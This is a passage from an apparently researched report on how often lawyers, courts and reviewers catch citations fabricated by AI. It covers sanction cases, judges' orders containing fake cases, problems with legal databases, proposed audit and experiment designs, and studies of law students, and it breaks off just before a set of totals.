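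The lawyers filed what looked like court opinions, but ChatGPT had also written those, and they cited further cases that did not exist. According to Castel's order, one of the lawyers already knew that the full text of one case could not be found and had kept silent. A Delaware judge repeats this detail in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.* (Choe-Groves).

On 22 June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he sanctioned them largely for defending the fake opinions after others had questioned them. He ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to send letters about what had happened to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, as well as to their client. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

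Counts of the fakes differ even in this case, which is probably the most closely studied. Charlotin mentions at least six invented decisions in his summary but codes ten fabricated items. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, counted seven when it described the case in February 2026. To calculate a detection rate, a researcher would first have to decide whether to count a fake once or every time it appears, and whether to include fakes cited inside other fakes.

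### *Noland v. Land of the Free*: the opponent did not notice

The plaintiff in *Noland*, an employment case, lost in the trial court and appealed to California's Court of Appeal. Her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations from court decisions, and 21 of them were fabricated. Most of the decisions were real but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist.

The appeal judges noticed and ordered the lawyer to explain himself. He said he had written the drafts, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and run the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He had not read the final text before filing it, and had not known that such programs invent quotations. On 12 September 2025 the court fined him $10,000.

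The judges refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs. According to the opinion, as quoted in the ABA Journal, the opposing lawyers had not reported the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from the court's order. They had a strong incentive to check the citations, but looking up the cases in a database would have exposed only the few invented ones, not the false quotations from real cases.

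Two months later, a Minnesota court made the same complaint in *Nuvola v. Wright*, where the fabrications were easier to catch. One side cited cases that did not exist, and the opposing lawyer did not check them. The judge found this "troubling" and wrote that the court should not be the "last line of defense against citations to fictional cases". The opposing lawyer avoided sanctions because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

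*Noland* and *Nuvola* are the clearest evidence in the court records that practising lawyers can read an opponent's brief and miss its fabricated citations. Two cases are too few to estimate how often that happens.

### When several lawyers sign

*Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a case in Kansas, shows that extra signatures can give little protection against fabricated citations. Six lawyers were on record for Lexos, and five of them signed papers filed in July 2025 that contained fabricated and misrepresented authorities. One of the five had put ChatGPT results into the drafts. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that the other four did not know this, and that those from one of the firms said they don't allow AI in drafting briefs.

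On 2 February 2026 Judge Julie Robinson ruled that all five had broken Rule 11, because anyone who signs a filing has a duty to look into the law it cites and cannot delegate that duty to a colleague. She thought the others had put one signer in an untenable position, and she released that signer from further sanctions. She sanctioned the other four in proportion to their part in the violations (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026).

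If five people independently checked a brief and each caught only half of the fake citations, about 3% of the fakes would remain. In *Lexos*, five lawyers signed, but the fakes remained because the others relied on the one who had done the drafting.

In a Delaware federal case, the court discovered that a 2025 brief contained authorities invented by AI. Three lawyers were responsible for the brief. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who files papers for colleagues from elsewhere, and he had received the brief at the last minute. In November 2026, a magistrate judge found that all three had violated the rules of professional conduct. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two of them but spared the local counsel, who took responsibility for the errors anyway.

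Judges disagree on how far responsibility for fabricated citations extends. In *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank* (2026), the District of Columbia's highest local court could not find several cases cited in the bank's brief, and four did not exist. The court wrote that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility". ComplexDiscovery reports that one judge on the panel argued at length for a narrower reading of that line.

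### Who finds the errors

Nobody seems to have gone through these decisions to record who found each error. Pfefferkorn recorded the lawyers' side, firm size and AI tool. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 cases in *After the Hallucination* to learn what affects the punishment, and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, which delay, concealment and blame-shifting can increase.

The best available evidence on who finds fabricated citations is a small sample of 14 US cases in which the order, or a summary of it, indicates who raised the problem. The opposing side did so in six, including *Mata* and the Texas case *Rochon Eidsvig Rochon Hafer v. JGB Collateral*. In two others, *Grimmer v. Citibank* and *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, the defendant used a reply to point out non-existent cases, according to Charlotin. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et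 al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants identified fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief.

In the sixth, *Moulder v. Davis School* (2026), the defendants' lawyers discovered the non-existent cases and agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers to settle the matter for $1,525.50 in legal fees. The incident is on record only because the court later ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to explain why it should not sanction them. Other lawyers have presumably made such agreements without any court finding out.

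The court seems to have found the errors in the other eight cases. Five are *Noland*, *Nuvola*, *Douglas*, the Delaware case with the local lawyer and the Nebraska appeal. The other three are *David v. George Chiala Farms*, which is also in Charlotin's list; a habeas case that Coggins (2026) describes in *Daniel James Cummins v. Moises Becerra, et al*; and a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026). In *Douglas*, the bank's opponent was representing himself, so there was no opposing lawyer to check the citations.

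The six-to-eight ratio is not reliable because these cases are not a random sample, and some drew attention because the opposing lawyer had missed something. All but one involve fakes filed by lawyers, whereas most entries in the list come from pro se litigants, whose opponents often have lawyers. When an order credits "the court", it is also rarely clear whether the judge or a clerk looked up the citation. Still, the cases suggest that opposing lawyers and courts both catch some fakes.

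Court records rarely show people catching their own errors after filing. In *Disruptive Resources*, a patent case, the plaintiff's lawyer discovered that an AI tool had put wrong arguments about the meaning of the patent's terms into his brief. He told the other side, and the two sides informed the court. The judge did not sanction him. The authorities he cited were real, though, so this is not an example of a lawyer catching his own fabricated citation.

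### What lawyers said about not checking

Lawyers often give lack of time as an explanation. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which they did so, including *Lexos*, where the lawyer who had used ChatGPT told the judge that his mother and aunt were in hospital when he drafted the brief and that both died shortly afterwards. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, health problems, caring for relatives, and misplaced trust in colleagues and staff. She says that in many of the 114 cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong.

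Some lawyers believed they had taken precautions. The lawyer in *Noland* had used other AI programs to check his work. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a lawyer entered cases from his own research into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. According to Charlotin's entry, the filing contained three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. A lawyer who starts from real cases may well think the citations don't need checking.

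Other lawyers lost track of what they had reviewed. The lawyer in *Disruptive Resources* jumped between sections while editing and missed a one-page section, though he believed he had covered the whole brief. Neither he nor the lawyer in *Noland* read the final draft in full, which would have taken no special knowledge of AI.

In nearly all these explanations, the lawyers skipped looking up the cases or thought that someone or something else had done it. The exception is *Mata*, where a lawyer couldn't find one of the cases and carried on anyway. These explanations are weak evidence that reviewers miss invented cases mainly because they don't look them up. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and gets no result will normally delete it, so invented cases caught this way don't reach a court. Lawyers also give these explanations to a judge who is deciding how to punish them, so they have a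 strong reason to mention a family illness and not to admit indifference.

### The missing denominator

A detection rate is the number of faulty citations that a checker found divided by the number that were there to find. The court records contain only the first number. How many decisions end up in a list like Charlotin's depends on three things at once:

entries = faulty filings × share that someone notices × share of those that reach the list

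The number of entries in the list doesn't show how well checking works. Suppose that half of all noticed fakes end up in the list. The 1,492 US entries could then come from about 3,300 faulty filings if readers noticed 90% of them, or from about 30,000 if readers noticed only 10%.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 and listed in Docket Alarm, a commercial database of court records. That is one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002%. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has an interest in lawyers not being too frightened of AI, but it acknowledges that the count includes only hallucinations that someone caught, and that the 40 million cases include all those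 in which nobody used AI.

The estimate's 40 million cases presumably also include many that ended without anyone filing a brief that cites a court decision. The numerator, 955 US cases, is out of date. Clio used the same number in an earlier version of the page, when the worldwide count was about 1,400 rather than 1,600. With Vaquill's October count of 1,492 and the same 40 million, the result would be about one in 27,000. Neither figure measures how well anyone checks citations, because a low rate could mean that fakes are rare or that people rarely notice them.

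In principle, comparing what two independent checkers find can show how much both miss. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose opposing lawyers flagged 60 faulty filings, the court separately flagged 50, and 30 were on both lists. The lawyers caught 30 of the court's 50, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all faulty filings, the total was about 100. The two lists together cover 80, so both missed about 20.

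Researchers can't do this calculation from court records because the two checks aren't independent. Once the opposing lawyer has flagged a fake in a reply, the judge knows about it. The judge in the Pennsylvania case came close to separating the checks when he found eight bad citations and then waited to see whether the opposing lawyers would find them too. If many judges did that and recorded the results, researchers could estimate how often opposing lawyers catch the fakes that a court catches. But they would underestimate how many fakes are missed if judges and lawyers tend to overlook the same ones.

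### What an audit would need

The direct solution is to check every citation in a random sample of court filings, whether or not anyone complained. Nobody seems to have done this for filings from the chatbot era. Searches of published judgments are no substitute, because they find only what judges chose to write about. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that one such search, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

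Liu and colleagues' citation-checking software incidentally found more than ten typos in the professional briefs in their test set, which were written before chatbots. These were typos rather than fabricated citations, but they had gone unnoticed for years.

In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) has already checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and Yin conservatively estimates 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. The moderators who screen papers before posting and the journals that publish them caught only a fraction. The comparison with law is imperfect because scientific reviewers are not lawyers and have no opponent who gains from exposing a fake.

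A legal version would need a large random sample of all filings that cite cases, from a defined set of courts and months. If one filing in 200 contains a fabricated citation, an auditor would have to check 10,000 filings to find about 50 faulty ones. If the opposing side or the court had flagged 25 of those 50, the estimated detection rate would be 50%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

At 20 citations per filing, that means 200,000 lookups, most of which software could do. If a free database failed to find about one citation in ten, as CourtListener did for Liu and colleagues, people would have to look up the other 20,000 in a commercial one. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. Checking quotations and holdings takes much longer, so the auditor would probably do that for a smaller random subset. Sampling more heavily from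 courts with many pro se litigants would turn up more fakes for the same effort, but the auditor would have to correct for it in the final estimate.

The people checking the citations should not know whether anyone had already challenged a filing, since they would search harder in filings they knew to be bad. They would also need a comparison sample from before 2022 to learn how many false citations come from ordinary typing errors.

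After finding the faulty citations, the auditor would wait for the cases to end and read the court files to see who had objected to what. Some catches wouldn't appear in the files, because a clerk may notice that a cited case doesn't exist and quietly ignore it, or lawyers may resolve the matter between themselves, as they first did in *Moulder*. To find these, the auditor would have to ask the lawyers and clerks what they had noticed, preferably soon after the case closed and with a promise of confidentiality.

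## Court records: fabricated citations in judges' own orders

In a handful of known cases, false citations also got past the judge and into a court order. In some, the judge or a member of staff had used a chatbot. In others, the judge had signed an order drafted by one side's lawyer. A judge can also believe a party's brief and copy its citations into a ruling. In the best-documented example, a California dispute with the insurer State Farm, the man deciding the matter nearly did this but looked up the cases first.

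### The judge or a member of staff used a chatbot

Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June 2025 in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in it, and he withdrew it the next day. In a letter asking for an explanation, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists the errors the lawyers had found. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody had accused them of making, included quotations that were not in the cited decisions, and described motions to dismiss as denied when other courts had granted them.

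Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) found no sign of invented cases among the errors. Lawyers in a separate case had complained about the opinion earlier in July.

Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both his chambers and the school. Draft opinions normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results his clerks verify. This opinion was an early draft that had not gone through that review and should never have gone onto the docket, the court's public record of the case. Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing and tightened the review.

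Three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought partly by a teachers' federation. According to MeriTalk, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations from four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. Wingate (2025) explained, much as Neals had, that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in drafting the order and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. A second clerk now reviews every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case to the final version.

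In the third case, the judge used the AI tool herself. She was a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, hearing a land dispute. The defendants objected to a report by a lawyer the court had appointed to inspect the property. She rejected their objection in August 2025, citing four rulings. The defendants' lawyer told the state's High Court that none of the four existed.

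The High Court asked the judge to explain. As Tilhari, in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, recounts, she reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the rulings were genuine. She searched law journals and official databases only after the High Court's request, and found none of them. (One of the four, as the higher courts reproduce it, dates from the year 1071, though that may be a typing error for 1971.)

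The High Court upheld her decision in January 2026 because it considered the law she had applied correct, regardless of what she had cited. But in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), an order of 27 February, the judges declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct and not merely an error. They barred the trial court from acting on the inspection report until they had decided the appeal.

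The accounts of this case conflict. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a litigant had cited the fake rulings to the trial court. The judge's own report seems more reliable, since she was admitting a mistake she could have blamed on someone else.

### The judge signed a lawyer's draft

*Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) notes that judges in many US state courts rely on lawyers to draft their orders. In it, law professor Eugene Volokh wrote that he had not previously seen a court point out that a judge's order contained a likely AI-hallucinated citation.

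The order came from a Georgia divorce case. A husband obtained the divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by publishing a notice. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases that seem not to exist. The trial judge denied her request in an order that relied on two of them. According to the order, the husband's lawyer had prepared it.

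In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the wife pointed out on appeal that the trial court's order cited two fake cases. The husband's lawyer did not address this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were either invented or irrelevant to the claims they were cited for. Georgia's Court of Appeals vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. It made no finding on who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

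Finding the fake cases may have saved the wife's appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law when there is no transcript. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases rebutted this presumption.

The same thing happened in a murder case less than three months later. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years, had asked a Georgia trial court for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI software to write the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request, and did not verify the citations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the trial judge signed and issued the order as drafted.

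The order stood for six months before anyone publicly questioned its citations. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*, the chief justice of Georgia's Supreme Court brought them up at the hearing of Payne's appeal in March 2026. The prosecutor replied that she did not believe the citations were in her version of the order. She later acknowledged in an affidavit that she had drafted the order with AI.

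The Supreme Court first listed nine citations in the order that either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for, and then identified at least two more. In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), it suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, vacated the order, and instructed the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. Land does not mention any earlier objection from Payne's lawyers. If they hadn't made one, the prosecutor, the defence and the trial judge had all failed to catch the fake citations.

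When the same lawyer writes the brief and the order, a fake citation can pass from one to the other without anyone having to look at the case. Judges who write their own orders often open a decision to see how to describe it, which they don't need to do when they sign a finished draft.

### State Farm: the reader looked

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing State Farm and wanted internal documents that the insurer considered privileged, meaning it could lawfully withhold them. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to resolve this part of the case. On 14 April 2025 her lawyers sent him a ten-page brief with 27 citations. According to Wilner's order, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), one of the lawyers had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who copied its research into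 the brief. The colleagues did not know about the AI, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations.

Some of the authorities persuaded Wilner, "or at least intrigued" him, so he went to Westlaw to read them. One opinion did not contain the long quotation that the brief attributed to it. He couldn't find the other, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation or by name. Within about four hours of receiving the brief, he asked the lawyers to check both. Two hours later they sent a new version without those two errors, with a note thanking him for catching them, but about half a dozen other errors remained.

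He was not satisfied, so he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and ordered one of them to check every citation personally. It was only after this that he learned about the AI and discovered that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. He disregarded the briefs, refused Lacey's request for the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the episode had almost led to "including those bogus materials in a judicial order".

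The check worked because Wilner looked up the cases, out of interest rather than suspicion. Fabricated cases often support an argument suspiciously well, which may make a judge more likely to want to read them. He quickly and correctly identified two faulty citations on his first reading, but there were about nine. He might not have noticed any if the fakes had supported only routine points he had no reason to look up. Knowing the law would not have helped much either, since he observed that the false citations described it fairly accurately.

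Wilner also had better conditions for checking than many judges. He had been appointed to deal with one dispute and had Westlaw open. His fees for handling the false citations came to about $26,100. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, whose court is one of the country's busiest, wrote in July 2025 that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding AI citations, according to Bloomberg Government. But Wilner could not rely on State Farm's lawyers to catch the errors first, because both sides had filed their briefs at the same time.

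In their revised brief, Lacey's lawyers dealt with the two errors they had been told about but left the others. A judge who finds one false citation should therefore ask for every citation to be checked.

Tilhari quotes two English cases from May 2025 that show what fuller checks can find. In one, a judge's assistant listed 45 citations from a claim against Qatar National Bank and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. In the other, a regulator's lawyers listed 27 authorities that they said were false, but the judge thought two of them were real decisions cited with a misspelt name or the wrong court. So judges also have to check accusations of fabrication before repeating them in a ruling.

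### Automation bias or trust in a person?

The Vijayawada judge is the clearest example of automation bias. She took the rulings straight from an AI tool, although she could have checked them in available databases. Even her case is uncertain, because she was using the tool for the first time and may not have known that it could invent rulings. If so, a single warning might have been enough, but if she would have trusted the tool even after a warning, she would need a fixed routine, such as saving a copy of each ruling before signing.

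The R Street Institute, a think tank, attributes the New Jersey and Mississippi orders to automation bias too. That may be true, but neither judge explains what the intern or the clerk believed about the AI's output. They could have assumed that someone would check an early draft later, as normally happens in a judge's office. By the judges' accounts, the orders went out because nobody did that check.

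These accounts are hardly neutral. Both judges were answering a senator's questions, and releasing an unreviewed draft is less embarrassing than reviewing it and missing the errors. Neither judge says whether he read the draft or how it came to be docketed. If reviewers did read it, they need to check more carefully, and a rule against releasing unreviewed drafts would not solve the problem.

| Case | Most likely cause | Remedy that fits |
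| --- | --- | --- |
| Vijayawada land dispute | The judge trusted an AI tool | Find and save each ruling before signing |
| CorMedix | Staff released a draft without review | Block release until someone has compared quotations with their sources |
| Mississippi restraining order | Staff released a draft without review | Block release until someone has compared the draft with the case file |
| Georgia divorce | The judge trusted a lawyer's draft | Look up the cases in every proposed order |
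| *Payne* | The judge trusted a prosecutor's draft | Look up the cases and read what they decided |
| State Farm (near miss) | One firm trusted another firm's research | Check every citation before filing |

Neals's ban on AI is a weak remedy by itself, since the intern had already broken two bans. Putting the ban in writing may help, but checking every draft works even if an intern hides having used a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas instead encourages his staff to use AI but requires them to run everything it produces through Westlaw or Lexis. The federal courts' interim guidance, issued 11 days after the Mississippi order, also tells staff to verify all AI output, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

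Wingate's printouts would expose an invented case, because there would be nothing to print. Most of the errors reported in his order were about the parties and the evidence, which printouts of cases would not reveal. The second clerk could catch those errors by comparing the draft with the case file.

In the two Georgia cases, nothing suggests that the trial judges knew AI was involved. They trusted a lawyer, as judges have long done. Training judges to distrust AI would help only if they also suspected that a lawyer had used it. Georgia's Supreme Court has urged trial judges to review proposed orders with the understanding that AI may have written them. A court could also require lawyers to attach a copy of each cited opinion, which would stop most invented cases.

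### Fake cases inside legal databases

A fabricated case can enter a legal database even when a judge has identified it as fake. In *Mata*, Judge Castel discussed the invented cases by name and attached the text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his sanctions opinion, marked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), when Westlaw and Lexis added Castel's opinion in June 2023, both initially loaded the full text of *Varghese* and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

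This can mislead a checker who searches by name and takes any result as proof that the case exists. Watkins, for example, listed the fake Georgia cases in an appendix with full references, so a search for one of them can bring up a genuine opinion from a Georgia court. The checker has to open the result and see whether it is the case itself or a judge's criticism of it.

Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice at the top of opinions that discuss fabricated citations, and try not to link those citations to anything. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had such notices on 889 cases and Westlaw on 797. Both have occasionally mistakenly linked a fake case name to the real case with the same reference, so a checker who doesn't compare the names may think the citation is real. Lexis was introducing a system to prevent these links, and planned to tell readers what was wrong with each suspect citation.

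The notices are less suited to a judge's own errors. Westlaw's wording, as UNC Law Library quotes it, attributes the citations to "a party or counsel" and describes them as "not attributable to the Court". That is accurate for *Mata* but would be wrong for an order in which the judge had relied on a fake citation. A publisher also has little reason to add a notice until someone notices the problem. Before then, lawyers may find the fake citation in a court's decision and repeat it more confidently than if they had seen it in a brief.

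In the three weeks before Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it in support of their case. Anyone checking that citation would have found a genuine opinion by a federal judge. They could have discovered its false quotations only by also checking the sources Neals cited.

Neals and Wingate removed their flawed orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them, but this also makes the errors harder to study. Wingate's original order is still available as an exhibit to a motion, and the courts keep copies for their records.

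So far, the best-known fake case, *Varghese*, does not seem to have spread. By June 2026, courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as an example of a hallucination. Because *Varghese* is unusually famous, its history is weak evidence about obscure fakes that no one has exposed.

### What so few cases can show

These five orders and one near miss show that false citations can get past a judge, but not how often they do. Each is known only because someone noticed it. In four of the five orders, the objection that led to a correction came from the losing side's lawyers, who had a strong motive to read the order closely. An order may get no such reading if the losing side has no lawyer, can't afford to appeal, or settles.

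The cases also don't show which route is most common. An intern's false quotations in a closely watched securities case are probably more likely to be discovered than a fake case in a routine divorce order. Many state trial orders never reach the large legal databases. The federal courts' administrative office told Grassley that it does not systematically track even how judges respond to AI in parties' filings.

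An auditor could get a first estimate of how often judges' orders repeat the parties' fabricated citations by finding filings that contain such citations and checking the resulting orders. If none of 50 such orders repeated them, the true rate could still be around 6%, since at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no repeats about 5% of the time. To find fabricated citations that come from the court's own use of AI, the auditor would need a separate random sample of orders, saved on the day the courts issued them.

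## Controlled experiments with lawyers and law students

No experiment seems to have measured how many fabricated citations practising lawyers catch when the citations are planted in a document. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a wider gap. Williams read the rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts and lawyers, which treat careful human review as sufficient protection, and looked for evidence of how much review is enough. The existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a reader is to notice.

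Williams says a study would have to measure both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, which is the detection rate. The first rate matters because a lawyer who rejected every citation would catch every fake but also reject every genuine citation.

### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could give practising lawyers an ordinary job, such as answering an opponent's brief, with a realistic deadline and a Westlaw or Lexis account. The brief would cite 20 authorities, one of them faulty. The researchers would not mention citations until afterwards, because people who know a study is about fakes will look up more cases than usual. Each lawyer could take part only once, for the same reason.

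A second group would get the same brief with an instruction to check every citation. If this group caught far more fakes, most of the first group's misses would be due to not checking. But the instruction might make little difference. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams cites, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, and one of its lawyers filed hallucinations anyway.

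The researchers should log every search and every opinion a lawyer opens. If 55% of the lawyers looked up the fake case and 54% reported it, almost everyone who looked it up would have judged correctly. For a misrepresented holding, 55% might open the opinion but only 35% notice the problem.

Asking lawyers how carefully they check would be a poor substitute for the log. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they verify AI citations. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated themselves at 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. But students who check more will also find more fakes, so the survey can't show which came first. It also can't show how many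 fakes either group missed.

The log should also distinguish opening an opinion from reading an AI summary of it. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI summary of it. Those who read the summary could not answer the same questions correctly or fully. A lawyer who checks a holding against a summary might miss the detail that makes the citation wrong.

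Some of the material for the test already exists. Liu and colleagues built 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected errors to test software, and lawyers could be tested on the same errors to compare them directly with the software. Researchers would have to put the excerpts back into full-length briefs, since a short passage contains too few citations to make a fake hard to spot. They would also need newly invented cases, because a lawyer who looked up *Varghese* would find pages of commentary on *Mata*.

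Experiments could also vary what lawyers believe about who wrote a document. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness and language of documents labeled as written by AI or by a person. The study measured their impressions rather than whether they found errors. Using the same labels on documents that contain a fabricated citation would show whether lawyers look up more cases when they suspect a chatbot wrote the document.

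The test would need many lawyers, because each provides only one chance to catch a fake. If the true detection rate is 60%, testing 200 lawyers would give an estimate within about seven percentage points of it. Measuring all five types of citation error this precisely would take 1,000 lawyers. At three hours each and an assumed $300 an hour, their time alone would cost $900,000. Law students are much cheaper, which may be why the most similar experiments used them.

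A law firm could run a smaller version of this experiment on its own drafts, much as Evans and colleagues added mammograms to radiologists' normal workload. The firm would insert fabricated citations after drafting and remove any that reviewers missed before filing. This would test lawyers at work, but a firm willing to do it probably checks citations more carefully than most.

### Hallucinations left in finished work

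*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows how many errors remain in the work people hand in after using AI. Upper-level law students at Minnesota and Michigan completed six realistic assignments with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources and writes from them; with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model; or without AI.

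In the working paper of March 2025, the researchers reported the following hallucinations in the submitted assignments:

| Condition | Hallucinations |
| --- | --- |
| Vincent AI | 3 |
| No AI | 4 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

These counts come from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the working paper. vLex made Vincent at the time. The counts may have changed before publication. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a sample of 127 students for the working paper, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports 137 for the published article. The published article's abstract states only that Vincent avoided introducing more hallucinations.

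The rates were low in every condition. If all 127 students completed all six assignments, and these were evenly divided, each condition had about 254 assignments. That is one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 64 without AI. With such small counts, chance could explain much of the difference. If hallucinations were equally likely with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. The press release emphasizes that Vincent hallucinated "even less" than the students, but the difference was one hallucination.

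The counts can't be turned into a detection rate, because they leave out the hallucinations that students removed:

hallucinations left = hallucinations in the AI's output × share that the student missed

The 11 hallucinations that remained with o1-preview could be what was left after the students caught one of 12, or after they caught 99 of 110 (90%). Comparing the students' chats with their finished assignments would show which is closer. Vincent's low count is ambiguous in the same way. Its users may have checked more carefully because the tool pointed them to sources, or they may have had fewer hallucinations to catch.

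Not all of these hallucinations were fabricated citations, either. Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, quotes the working paper's statement that o1-preview occasionally produced "entirely fabricated" cases. But the students who worked without AI presumably didn't invent cases, so their four hallucinations are more likely to be misdescribed sources or muddled references.

The trial still shows that people with at least a year of legal training can hand in work containing hallucinations when they use a general-purpose model. They had less to lose than a lawyer, since no judge would sanction them. Commercial interest seems a minor worry, because two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research, and Schwarcz and colleagues report that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but no money.

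### When AI edits a good draft

A second trial at Minnesota gives some reason to doubt that knowing a subject well helps a lawyer reject bad suggestions from an AI. Nicholas Bednar, Schwarcz and two colleagues gave about 100 upper-level law students a series of tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the last task, in which everyone had 20 minutes to revise their own memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

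Weaker memos often improved. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, stronger ones sometimes got worse, apparently because students let the AI's revisions replace their own thinking, even though they had just shown that they understood the problem. The lawyer in *Noland* ran a similar risk when he let ChatGPT polish his brief.

Part of the decline may be regression to the mean, because memos whose marks were unusually high or low partly by luck tend to score closer to the average the next time. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group for measuring this effect. The students also worked from five supplied sources and had little occasion to cite invented cases, so the trial is evidence about accepting bad edits in general.

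*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which some law students were given GPT-4 and graders marked the results without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The trial wasn't designed to show whether people use the time saved to check citations.

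### Law students checking debt claims

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a measured detection rate for people with legal training. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The experiment used cases brought by companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. California law requires such a company to document its claim, for instance by stating the date of the last payment and supporting it with a sworn declaration.

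The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes with help from a court attorney, and randomly divided them into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 real case files, which averaged about 55 pages, and had up to ten minutes per file to decide whether it met each of seven requirements. One group worked alone, while the other saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each one, with a short explanation and quotations from the file.

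The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%. It also cut the time per requirement by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. The students' confidence rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

Accuracy hides how many defects the students missed, because most requirements were met. Worledge and colleagues also published detection rates and precision for each requirement, and adding these up gives approximate totals over the 1,428 decisions in each group:

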